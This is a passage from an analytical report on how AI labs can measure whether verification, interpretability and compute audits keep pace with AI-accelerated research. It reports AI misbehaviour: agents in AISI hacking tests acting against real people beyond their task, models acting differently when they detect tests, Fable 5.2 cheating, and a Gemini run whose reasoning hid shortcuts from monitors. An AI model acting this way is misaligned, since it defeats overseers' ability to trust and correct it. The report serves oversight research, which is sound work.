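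Those calculations leave out false alarms. Every model in Sheshadri and colleagues' study had a planted behaviour, and the scoring did not penalise the investigator for its nine wrong guesses. A lab that runs its own exercise should include some models with no planted behaviour and tell investigators that it has done so. It should also count how often investigators name the behaviour with their first guess. Even then, a behaviour planted in a few hours of training may be easier or harder to find than one that developed over months of ordinary training.

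### How much interpretability tools account for

Finding a behaviour is easier than explaining how the model produces it. Some interpretability tools, such as the widely used sparse autoencoder, break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, called features, which people may be able to name. For example, one feature might be active whenever the text mentions a legal contract.

To measure how much such a tool captures, researchers run the model on ordinary text and record its loss (lower is better). They then replace the activity at one point inside the model with the tool's reconstruction of it and record the loss again. Finally, they delete that activity altogether, which is called ablation, to see how badly the model does without it. The share of loss recovered is

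loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

If the ablated loss is 8.0, the reconstructed loss is 3.5 and the original loss is 3.0, the result is 4.5 ÷ 5.0, or 90%.

Recovering 90% of the difference in loss does not mean that researchers understand 90% of the model. A model with a loss of 8.0 can barely produce language, so a tool can recover most of the difference by capturing grammar and common words. In the usual units, the remaining half point, from 3.0 to 3.5, lowers the typical probability that the model gives the correct next piece of text from 5% to 3%. To judge how much this matters, the lab could look for an older, smaller model with a loss of 3.5. If that model is far less capable, the missing 10% includes much of what makes the new one worth studying.

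The percentage also depends on how researchers remove the activity. If they replaced it with its average value instead of zero, the ablated loss might be 5.0. The same reconstruction would then recover 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 75%. Labs can compare their figures only if they use the same ablation method, text and part of the model. Replacing the activity with its reconstruction at many points at once is a harder test, because the errors can build up.

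Because loss is an average, rare behaviour hardly affects it. A reconstruction could leave out everything involved in deceiving users once in 100,000 replies and still recover almost all the loss. Even an exact copy of the activity, which would score 100%, wouldn't explain anything, so researchers still have to work out what the features mean.

A more direct measure is how often researchers can explain a behaviour they didn't choose. The lab draws a random sample of the model's replies, because researchers would probably choose ones that their tools handle well. For each reply, the researchers propose an internal cause and predict what will happen if they strengthen or suppress the features involved. The explanation counts only if the prediction comes true. If ten of 40 replies are successfully explained, the rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 40%.

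Five of the tools in the 2026 planted-trait study read or altered the model's internal activity. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the lighter training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

This is weak evidence that interpretability already gives labs much practical understanding of their models, because better prompts helped more. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigating agent ignored, confused with noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. A stronger agent or an experienced researcher might have got more out of the same tools. The study also measured how often the agent identified a behaviour, which it could do without explaining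 the cause.

### Counting surprises

A lab can also learn how well it understands its models by tracking surprises. A surprise here is an important behaviour that no earlier test or forecast had identified and that staff first noticed after internal use or release. For each one, the lab records how serious it was, who noticed it and when. It then searches its old logs for the first occurrence to find out how long the behaviour went unnoticed.

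Some surprises happen because nobody had a suitable test. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which monitors rely on. People learned this only after the model's release, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist earlier.

Other surprises happen during the tests themselves. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), testers had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents went beyond the task. AISI paused its riskiest tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

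Several organisations have had incidents like this one, so a lab should also record whether anyone had already reported the same kind of behaviour. The first case of an agent attacking outsiders during a test may be hard to foresee, but a lab that has read about that case and still fails to foresee the next one has not applied what was already known.

A low count is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, in ChatGPT conversations across four releases. That could mean OpenAI understood these models well, but the study could also have missed other misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers set out to detect only new misbehaviour that occurred in at least about three in 100,000 conversations. In a service with a million conversations a day, something just below that threshold could happen almost 30 times a day. The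 study also left out business customers and coding agents, so its count would not have included an event like the break-in at Hugging Face.

A fall in the number of recorded surprises may even be a bad sign. If agents are becoming harder to monitor, as Taylor and colleagues found, the number could fall because the lab's monitors miss more surprises.

A lab can estimate how many surprises it has missed by having two teams search the same logs separately. Suppose one team finds 12 important behaviours, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all the important behaviours, so its 10 imply a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so roughly four remain. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same subtle behaviours, as they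 probably would if they used the same AI monitor.

As with defect counts, comparisons between models need to cover equal periods, and also similar amounts of use. The lab could compare the surprises found in each model's first 60 days, per million conversations. It should treat the average time to discovery with caution, because the average leaves out surprises that nobody has found yet.

Chan and colleagues propose a related count of "AI subversion incidents", which they think companies could track with moderate effort. They suggest that governments could collect it confidentially. A lab that publishes its surprises may look worse than one that never searches for them, so confidential collection would reduce the incentive to search less.

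### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A lab can run suitable tests and still be surprised later if its model behaves differently when tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. To measure it, Williams and colleagues compared how GPT-5.2 behaved in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and in alignment tests for scheming and cheating. They ran these tests with settings like those OpenAI uses for its system cards.

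| Measure | Ordinary conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 identifies the record as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The first row measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked. The other two rows show what it thinks about without being asked, and probably understate its awareness, because a model can notice something without writing it down. In simulated conversations built from real ones, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use, so the simulations were much harder to recognise as tests.

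Models don't always behave better when they are aware of being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to respond safely. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was widest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose of the test.

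In another experiment at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's correct purpose moved the score substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the score substantially in the other. A lab should therefore try to find out what purpose its model attributes to a test, as well as whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

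*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. Adding the same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

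The added sentence also hints at what the test is measuring, so this result may not contradict OpenAI's. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison comes from one artificial task. Still, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of a wider set of such tasks, but it did cheat on a more ordinary programming test with a flawed scoring system. Someone who saw only the results from the wider set might have concluded that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

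A lab can repeat this check with little effort by running important tests with and without a sentence that reveals their purpose. If the results differ a lot, the test is a poor guide to ordinary use. If they don't, the model may behave the same whether or not it detects a test, or it may have detected the test both times. The lab therefore also needs to compare its test results with behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has begun tracking the difference between them.

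Outsiders may soon be able to add evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week arrangement in which the research organisation's staff will work inside OpenAI and investigate how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Their findings could show whether the tests miss behaviours that OpenAI's staff haven't thought to look for.

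### Google's misleading improvement

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which an indicator of cheating improved while the cheating itself probably increased. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected the reasoning the model wrote before answering. According to the passage Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

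As training went on, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its finished solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A lab that relied on reading the reasoning would have concluded that the model was openly considering far fewer shortcuts.

A rough calculation shows how far the indicators diverged. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall would therefore reflect a change in how the model wrote about shortcuts.

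The penalty seems to have caused the change. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google could see the problem because it had also examined the solutions. A lab that counts misbehaviour from a model's reasoning should keep a second count based only on what the model did, and check whether the two rise and fall together. If only the first count falls, the model will seem better behaved, but staff will have lost a way of seeing what it is doing.

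## Judging whether verification keeps pace and how much is enough

Google's two counts of shortcuts moved in opposite directions, and a lab that collects many of the figures described so far will often find that they conflict. For example, its spending on checking might rise while reviewers comment less on each line of code. To judge whether verification is keeping pace with development, the lab has to decide in advance which trends matter and what it will conclude if they conflict.

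### Three trends to read together

Verification keeps pace if the share of serious faults that get through doesn't grow as the amount of work grows. A lab can judge this from three figures, which it updates every quarter:

- the share of new code changes and experiments that get a check of a stated standard, grouped by risk so that a long but harmless file doesn't dominate;
- the share of deliberately planted faults that those checks catch, which measures their quality;
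- the escape rate, meaning the number of serious faults per 1,000 changes that get past the checks.

If faults are equally common in checked and unchecked work, the first two figures predict the third:

share of faults caught = share of work checked × share of faults that a check catches

The table shows two invented labs that start out identical. In both, 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and the research budget doubles over the year while the number of changes quadruples.

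| | Both labs, first year | Lab A, second year | Lab B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification share of research spending | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Changes per week | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Changes checked | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Planted faults caught | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| Faults that escape, per 1,000 changes | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Faults that escape, per week | 22 | 152 | 47 |

Comparing the labs only by the share of spending that goes to verification would wrongly favor Lab A over Lab B. Lab A kept its share steady and checked twice as many changes as before, but its output grew faster and its reviewers became less careful. Lab B cut its share and put the money into automated reviewers that it had tested on planted faults.

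Lab B is keeping pace by this definition, but the number of faults that escape each week has more than doubled. A lab should report both the rate, to show whether checking has kept up with the work, and the total, to show how many undetected faults are accumulating in code that later models depend on.

Escaped faults take months to surface, so the other two trends are the early warnings. A falling escape rate is reassuring only if those two have not worsened, because otherwise staff may have stopped finding faults. Chan and colleagues also recommend reading metrics together, and would be especially concerned if a lab gave AI more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work.

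A check can get worse even if nobody changes it. Researchers writing in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. Automated checks can also be weaker than they look. In March, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard set of tests. A lab should therefore keep changing its planted faults and include some that pass every automated test.

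### Measuring how fast models improve

The faster models improve, the more each check has to cover. If they improve twice as fast, a lab that tests a new model every three months faces twice as large a jump in ability each time. The volume of code is a poor guide to the pace of development, so METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on other evidence.

The main published measure of the pace of capability gains is an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests into one score, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If a lab's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, the pace has doubled. METR found roughly such a doubling at Anthropic after October 2025. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

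The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders who can see only public models may notice an acceleration late.

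The choice of test also affects how fast progress appears. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them. That measure came from a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not focused on in recent training. A lab that chose its own index could make its progress look faster or slower than it is.

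### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Lorica reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the attribution, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

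Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. If AI makes researchers faster, they can test more ideas, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress depends on both:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by people and by AI. Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the lab doubles its research compute to match. The extra labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, the extra compute alone would make it 1.37 times as fast, and both together would make it twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share would give AI 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion.

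The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither. Someone who wants to know what AI has caused could reasonably count both, but anyone deciding what to regulate needs them separated, because a limit on research compute would restrict only the compute. Tadepalli concludes that the result favours such limits. Publishing quarterly figures for research compute would let outsiders check how much it had grown.

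For verification, the number of experiments to review matters more than whether faster researchers or additional chips produced them.

### The sevenfold change in pretraining loss

A second measure of pace is how fast pretraining loss falls across OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

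If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by 17%. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier improvement was so slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Much of the progress in those years came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

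Forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research all at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog, whereas the fast decline could continue if AI is producing the new ideas. Only a few models have come out since the change, so we can't yet use the trend line to distinguish these explanations.

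Loss is better for tracking one lab than for comparing several, because labs use different training data and split text into different units. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test sample is small. Even for one lab, loss should appear next to a capability index that includes unreleased models, because loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

### Comparing the speed-up of safety and capabilities research

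Faster research is less worrying if AI speeds up safety work just as much. Chan and colleagues suspect it won't, because success in safety is harder to measure. An agent can try thousands of ways to raise a test score, but if models hide their misbehaviour, it may be unclear whether a new safety method has worked. Anthropic's agents did well on their safety problem, but people had given them a clear scoring rule.

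AI could instead speed up safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research often needs less compute and so may benefit more from faster workers. Suppose AI triples the effective labour on both sides. With the exponent of 0.55 in Tadepalli's model, capabilities research would go 1.8 times as fast. If safety research depended more on labour, with an exponent of 0.8, it would go 2.4 times as fast. Nobody has measured the exponent for safety research, so labs need to compare the two kinds of research directly.

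Chan and colleagues think the most straightforward methods are to test AI on sets of safety tasks and capabilities tasks, or to survey staff in both kinds of team. The survey needs a precise question, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* supplies one. AI gives a fourfold speed-up if the company would do equally well without AI but with employees who could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

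The wording of a survey question can change the answer a great deal. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, but its speed by 3. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, framing and limited answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

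Randomised trials avoid these problems in principle, but they require some people to work without AI. METR (2026) found that developers increasingly refused to take part because they didn't want to do that, which probably made AI look less useful than it is. METR also couldn't reliably measure time spent on a task when developers ran several agents at once. A lab could instead delay a new model for a randomly chosen half of its safety teams and half of its capabilities teams. Everyone would still have the previous model, and the lab could compare how much the new one helped safety work and capabilities work.

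Making researchers more productive probably speeds up research by a smaller factor. METR (2026) guessed that overall research at Anthropic would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which corresponds to research speed scaling as productivity to the power of 0.55. Cotra thinks it may have taken a roughly tenfold labour speed-up to double the pace at which models improve. Part of that improvement comes from growth in training compute, which hasn't accelerated, so better methods have to make up the difference. Each new method is also harder to find than the last. A lab should therefore compare its safety and capabilities teams on the same measure, either researchers' productivity or research results.

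The results help determine how many people safety research needs. Suppose 20% of a lab's researchers work on safety, and AI doubles their output but triples the output of capabilities researchers. Safety's share of total output would fall from 20% to about 14%. To bring it back to 20%, the lab would have to assign 27% of its researchers to safety.

### Minimum shares and caps

The best-known spending target dates from 2024, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. This category is much wider than verification, so a lab could meet the target by studying the social effects of AI without ever examining its own training code.

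To spend a third of its research budget on safety, a lab that puts 90% of that budget into compute and 10% into staff would need to give safety about 31% of its research compute, even if half of the staff money went to safety. That is roughly five times the 6% that Anthropic reported. Some of that compute might do little good, since many safety projects need few chips. The one-third share is better understood as a judgement about priorities than as an estimate of what safety requires.

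The AI Futures Project, where Dean and Larsen developed their compute disclosures, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Dean and Larsen also propose capping capabilities research. They estimate that limiting it to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

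A cap of this kind reduces the compute used for capabilities research only temporarily if the lab's total compute keeps growing. In their example, capabilities research starts with 66% of compute, so a 15% cap cuts it to less than a quarter of its former amount. If total compute then grows fourfold a year, capabilities research is back to its original amount after about 13 months. To keep the amount down, the cap would have to fall every year.

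Limits can also shift effort elsewhere. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a limit on pretraining would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. A cap on all capabilities compute prevents the first shift but only partly prevents the second, because some ideas need few experiments. Neither kind of limit guarantees more verification. In Dean and Larsen's slowed-down example, most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers.

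### Gan's model of who should pay for safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. The model covers a single lab over a period in which its AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Its main assumptions are:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Starting split of compute | 50% capabilities research, 5% safety research, 45% customers |
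| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months |
| Growth of total compute | Doubles every six months |
| Effect of halving research compute | Research slows to about 71% of its former pace |
| Services that customers can lose | 11.5% of what they would have received in the period |
| Longest permitted delay | 12 months |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a second version |

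Catastrophe here means people permanently losing control of AI. Some of the danger builds up with each month a capable model is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. Safety research reduces all later danger, so research done earlier reduces danger for more of the period.

Taking compute from customers doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but it prolongs the exposure at each stage and delays the benefits of finished models. In Gan's main case, spending customers' compute on safety early in the period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the second version. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

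The two results are closer than they look. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Probabilities of 75% and 51% correspond to hazards of 1.39 and 0.71, and probabilities of 25% and 14% correspond to hazards of 0.29 and 0.15. In both versions, the extra safety compute removes a little under half of the hazard. This reduction is therefore the model's main finding, since Gan took the starting probabilities from a scenario. Gan describes the results as conditional on judgements about risk, not as estimates of the real probability.

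The reduction depends on how much a unit of safety research achieves, which nobody knows. Gan also assumes that the rate of safety learning depends on the share of compute given to safety research, not the amount. Total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, so a lab that kept safety at 5% would be using eight times as much compute on it by the end but learning no faster. If the amount mattered, the same share would achieve more later, and the argument for devoting compute to safety early would be weaker.

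Whether customers or capabilities research should give up compute for verification also depends on how compute is divided. Customers are the better source only if they would receive at least 63.5% of the compute once capabilities research had finished. Below that share, they lose less if the research finishes later, so research should give up compute as well. Gan cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to things other than paying customers. With a research share that large, capabilities research becomes the better source.

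The model can help compare policies under stated assumptions. It can't establish how much verification is enough, because it represents safety as a single stock of knowledge, with no separate variable for whether staff understand their own code or would notice a faulty experiment.

### What chip designers have learned

Chip design has a long record of verification effort and its results. A mistake in a finished chip can force a company to revise the design and pay for another manufacturing run, so engineers test designs heavily beforehand. The Wilson Research Group surveys chip projects about every two years for Siemens, which sells chip-design software. In these surveys, verification takes roughly half or more of a project's time, and projects employ about as many verification engineers as designers.

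Results have worsened despite this effort. In the same surveys, the share of custom chips that worked well enough the first time to avoid another manufacturing run fell from 24% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, the lowest in about twenty years. Chips have become more complex, so verification may not have kept pace with the work, as happened at Lab A. An AI lab that devoted half its effort to verification could fall behind in the same way.

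AI labs could measure effort, staffing and results together every year. The nearest equivalent to first-time success might be the share of new models that need no safety fix, withdrawal or added restriction in their first 60 days of use. Like other measures that depend on finding faults, this share would rise if a lab stopped looking for them.

The ratios themselves don't transfer from chips to language models. Chip engineers check a design against a detailed specification, but no document fully describes how a language model should behave. A chip's failure is usually apparent once it is back from the factory, whereas a flaw in a model may stay hidden until an unusual request triggers it. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which chips don't do. These differences suggest that the same amount of checking provides less assurance about a model than about a chip. But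 a lab can correct much of its software within hours, which makes some mistakes far less serious than they would be in a chip.

### Fixed shares or thresholds that halt work

A fixed share is easy to write into a rule, and it makes a lab hire reviewers and build tools before it urgently needs them. Gan found little downside to committing to constant shares before knowing how well safety research works, as long as the safety work doesn't also make models more capable. But a lab can meet a fixed share by relabelling projects. The required share also doesn't change with results, and Lab A would have complied with a 10% minimum throughout.

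A threshold makes limits depend on results. Under the comprehension audit, for example, work stops if staff can't explain it. Bodkin and colleagues favour the audit because most other metrics don't define what value is too high. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits.

Many researchers doubt that anyone can set such levels well. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Participants were sceptical about defining effective red lines for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress that people fear. For instance, a rule that AI may lead no more than half of research tasks would be fairly easy to apply, but a lab might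 become dangerous at 40% or remain safe at 60%.

Anthropic's policy shows that even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Cotra explains that it defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 spans the threshold of 2, and Tadepalli's argument about compute is relevant to whether AI is a plausible cause. A related dispute concerns an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that early warning threshold.

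A rule can deal with this uncertainty by stating what has to be proved before a lab must act. If the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, a lab that must act only once it is clear that progress has doubled does not have to act, but a lab that must act unless it can show that progress has not doubled does. The second rule is stricter and would cause some unnecessary pauses, but it gives labs a reason to measure more precisely, whereas labs benefit from vague measurements under the first.

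Thresholds for verification are also easier to justify than thresholds for dangerous acceleration, because a lab can decide how many serious faults it will accept without predicting when AI research will run out of control. It can still choose the wrong number, and a count of familiar faults could look fine until a new kind appears. The researchers' doubts therefore still apply here, though less strongly.

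Suppose Lab A had promised that no more than 25 serious faults per 1,000 changes would escape. In its second year, its reviewers can check 1,600 changes a week and catch 60% of the faults in them. The lab would have to check 83% of its changes to keep the promise, so it could accept only 1,920 a week instead of 4,000. If better training or tools raised the catch rate to 85%, it could accept 2,720. The lab can slow down, improve its checks or hire more reviewers, but hiring and training take months. A minimum share for verification is useful mainly because of that delay, since a halt can stop unchecked work immediately but can't supply the people to check it.

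## Checking that a lab's reported figures are true

A rule that can halt a lab's work gives the lab a reason to misreport. If Lab A must slow down when more than 25 serious faults per 1,000 changes escape review, falsely reporting 24 costs less than hiring more reviewers. Outsiders therefore need a way to check such figures, and the most detailed plans for this concern compute. Chips are physical objects that must be sold, installed and powered. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) also points out that only a few companies have large amounts of computing power.

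### Two questions for the auditor

Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking whether the compute the auditor can see is allocated as the lab claims, and checking whether the lab is using any compute the auditor can't see.

Checking that a lab labels its computing jobs correctly is of little use without also checking that its log includes every job, and vice versa. Suppose a lab has chips equal to one million H100s and reports that 19% of its compute goes to capabilities research. An auditor reads the code behind a large sample of jobs and finds every label correct. If the lab also rents the equivalent of 50,000 H100s that never appear in its log, and uses them all for capabilities research, it is using the equivalent of 240,000 H100s for this research, 26% more than the 190,000 it reported.

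Hidden compute also matters for rules that don't mention compute. A lab might promise to monitor all its agents, or to wait several months before using a new model in its own research. It could break either promise on chips nobody is watching. To check the waiting period, an auditor would also have to separate the lab's own use of the model from its customers' use, and make sure the lab wasn't getting the same research done with another company's model.

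### Verified compute allocation disclosure

Lifland, Dean and Larsen propose to answer both questions with verified compute allocation disclosure. A lab regularly reports how it used its compute, and outside auditors, ideally with government support, check the report.

Once the lab has logged and classified its workloads, the auditor reclassifies a sample of them, preferably without seeing the lab's labels. The 30 or so randomly chosen non-capabilities projects that Dean and Larsen want each report to describe would be a good first sample. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the true figure were 2%, the chance would be 45%. If all 30 are correctly labelled, the 95% upper bound on the mislabelled share of that compute is 9.5%.

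A sample of 30 workloads with no mislabelling can still leave room for 9.5% of a category to be mislabelled. How much compute that represents depends on the size of the category. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that isn't slowing down, non-capabilities research takes 4% of all compute, so 9.5% of it is less than 0.4% of the total. Their slowed-down lab uses 51% of its compute to serve customers, so the same share would be 4.8% of the total, equal to a quarter of the lab's reported capabilities research. The auditor therefore needs samples from every category, with the largest from the largest categories. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from AI Futures Project, would have auditors check that work labelled as serving customers really does serve them, and that the lab isn't training on the results.

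Repetition also helps. Reports every two weeks would describe 780 projects in a year. If all of them were correctly labelled, the upper bound for the whole year would fall to about 0.4% of the category.

The lab supplies the project descriptions, so the auditor has to read the code and trace the outputs before accepting a label. When reviewers disagree, counting the work as capabilities research, in line with how Westover and Sheffield treat doubtful cases, would remove the lab's incentive to describe projects vaguely.

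The auditor looks for missing compute by comparing the log with an inventory of the lab's chips. The inventory should be based on evidence that the auditor collects directly from other companies, such as chip sellers' invoices, cloud providers' bills and electricity records. Site visits can then confirm that the chips are where the inventory lists them.

The published report should give separate error rates for mislabelled compute and compute that is unaccounted for, rather than one overall rate. A lab with 1% mislabelled and 5% unaccounted for has a very different problem from one with the reverse, and different people would have to fix it.

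### How much cheating the method could withstand

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even during a slowdown, but they base this on their own analysis of possible ways to cheat and countermeasures, not on a trial audit of a lab. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The 6% is best treated as a target for the first pilot to test.

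Even if the 6% error figure is right, its effect depends on what it is a percentage of. Under a rule that limits capabilities research to 15% of compute, a lab that reports 15% might really be using 15.9% if the error is 6% of the reported figure, which hardly matters. If the error is 6% of all compute, the lab might be using 21%, two fifths more than the rule allows. To be sure that the true share stayed below 15%, a regulator would then have to limit the reported share to 9%.

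Auditors have to look for a few general forms of misreporting. A lab can leave chips out of the log, mislabel capabilities research, or run the work on somebody else's compute. It can also split a large job into pieces that escape a rule about large jobs. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examined what cloud providers could observe and concluded that the providers could probably detect this splitting.

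Executives could deceive the auditor about the figures, or staff could hide work from the executives. Dean and Larsen expect that having to publish the figures would prompt a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might be enough to verify the figures if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. This is most plausible for large deceptions, which many employees would have to know about, and less so for a few mislabelled projects, which might involve only one team.

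### Measurements that don't depend on the lab's records

An auditor could check a lab's figures more reliably against evidence that the lab can't edit. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one source of such evidence, the electric current that a chip draws. He used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running a finished one. He then fitted a statistical model only to data from permitted work, which in this test was idling and running finished models, so an auditor would not need examples of cheating.

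The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When used as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is not enough to establish the rate, but if that rate held in a data centre, 1,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. To keep the workload manageable, an auditor could investigate only alarms that persisted or appeared on many chips at once.

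The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly during idle periods, so an auditor would notice the mistake. But if the recording included forbidden training, the monitor could miss later training without raising any false alarms. The auditor should therefore supervise the recording and choose what the chip runs during it.

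Measuring the electrical current a chip draws can show that it is training a model, but not why. This could help find an undeclared training run, but it couldn't distinguish a safety experiment from a capabilities experiment that puts the same load on the chip. Some capabilities research also consists of running models rather than training them, for instance to generate attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning.

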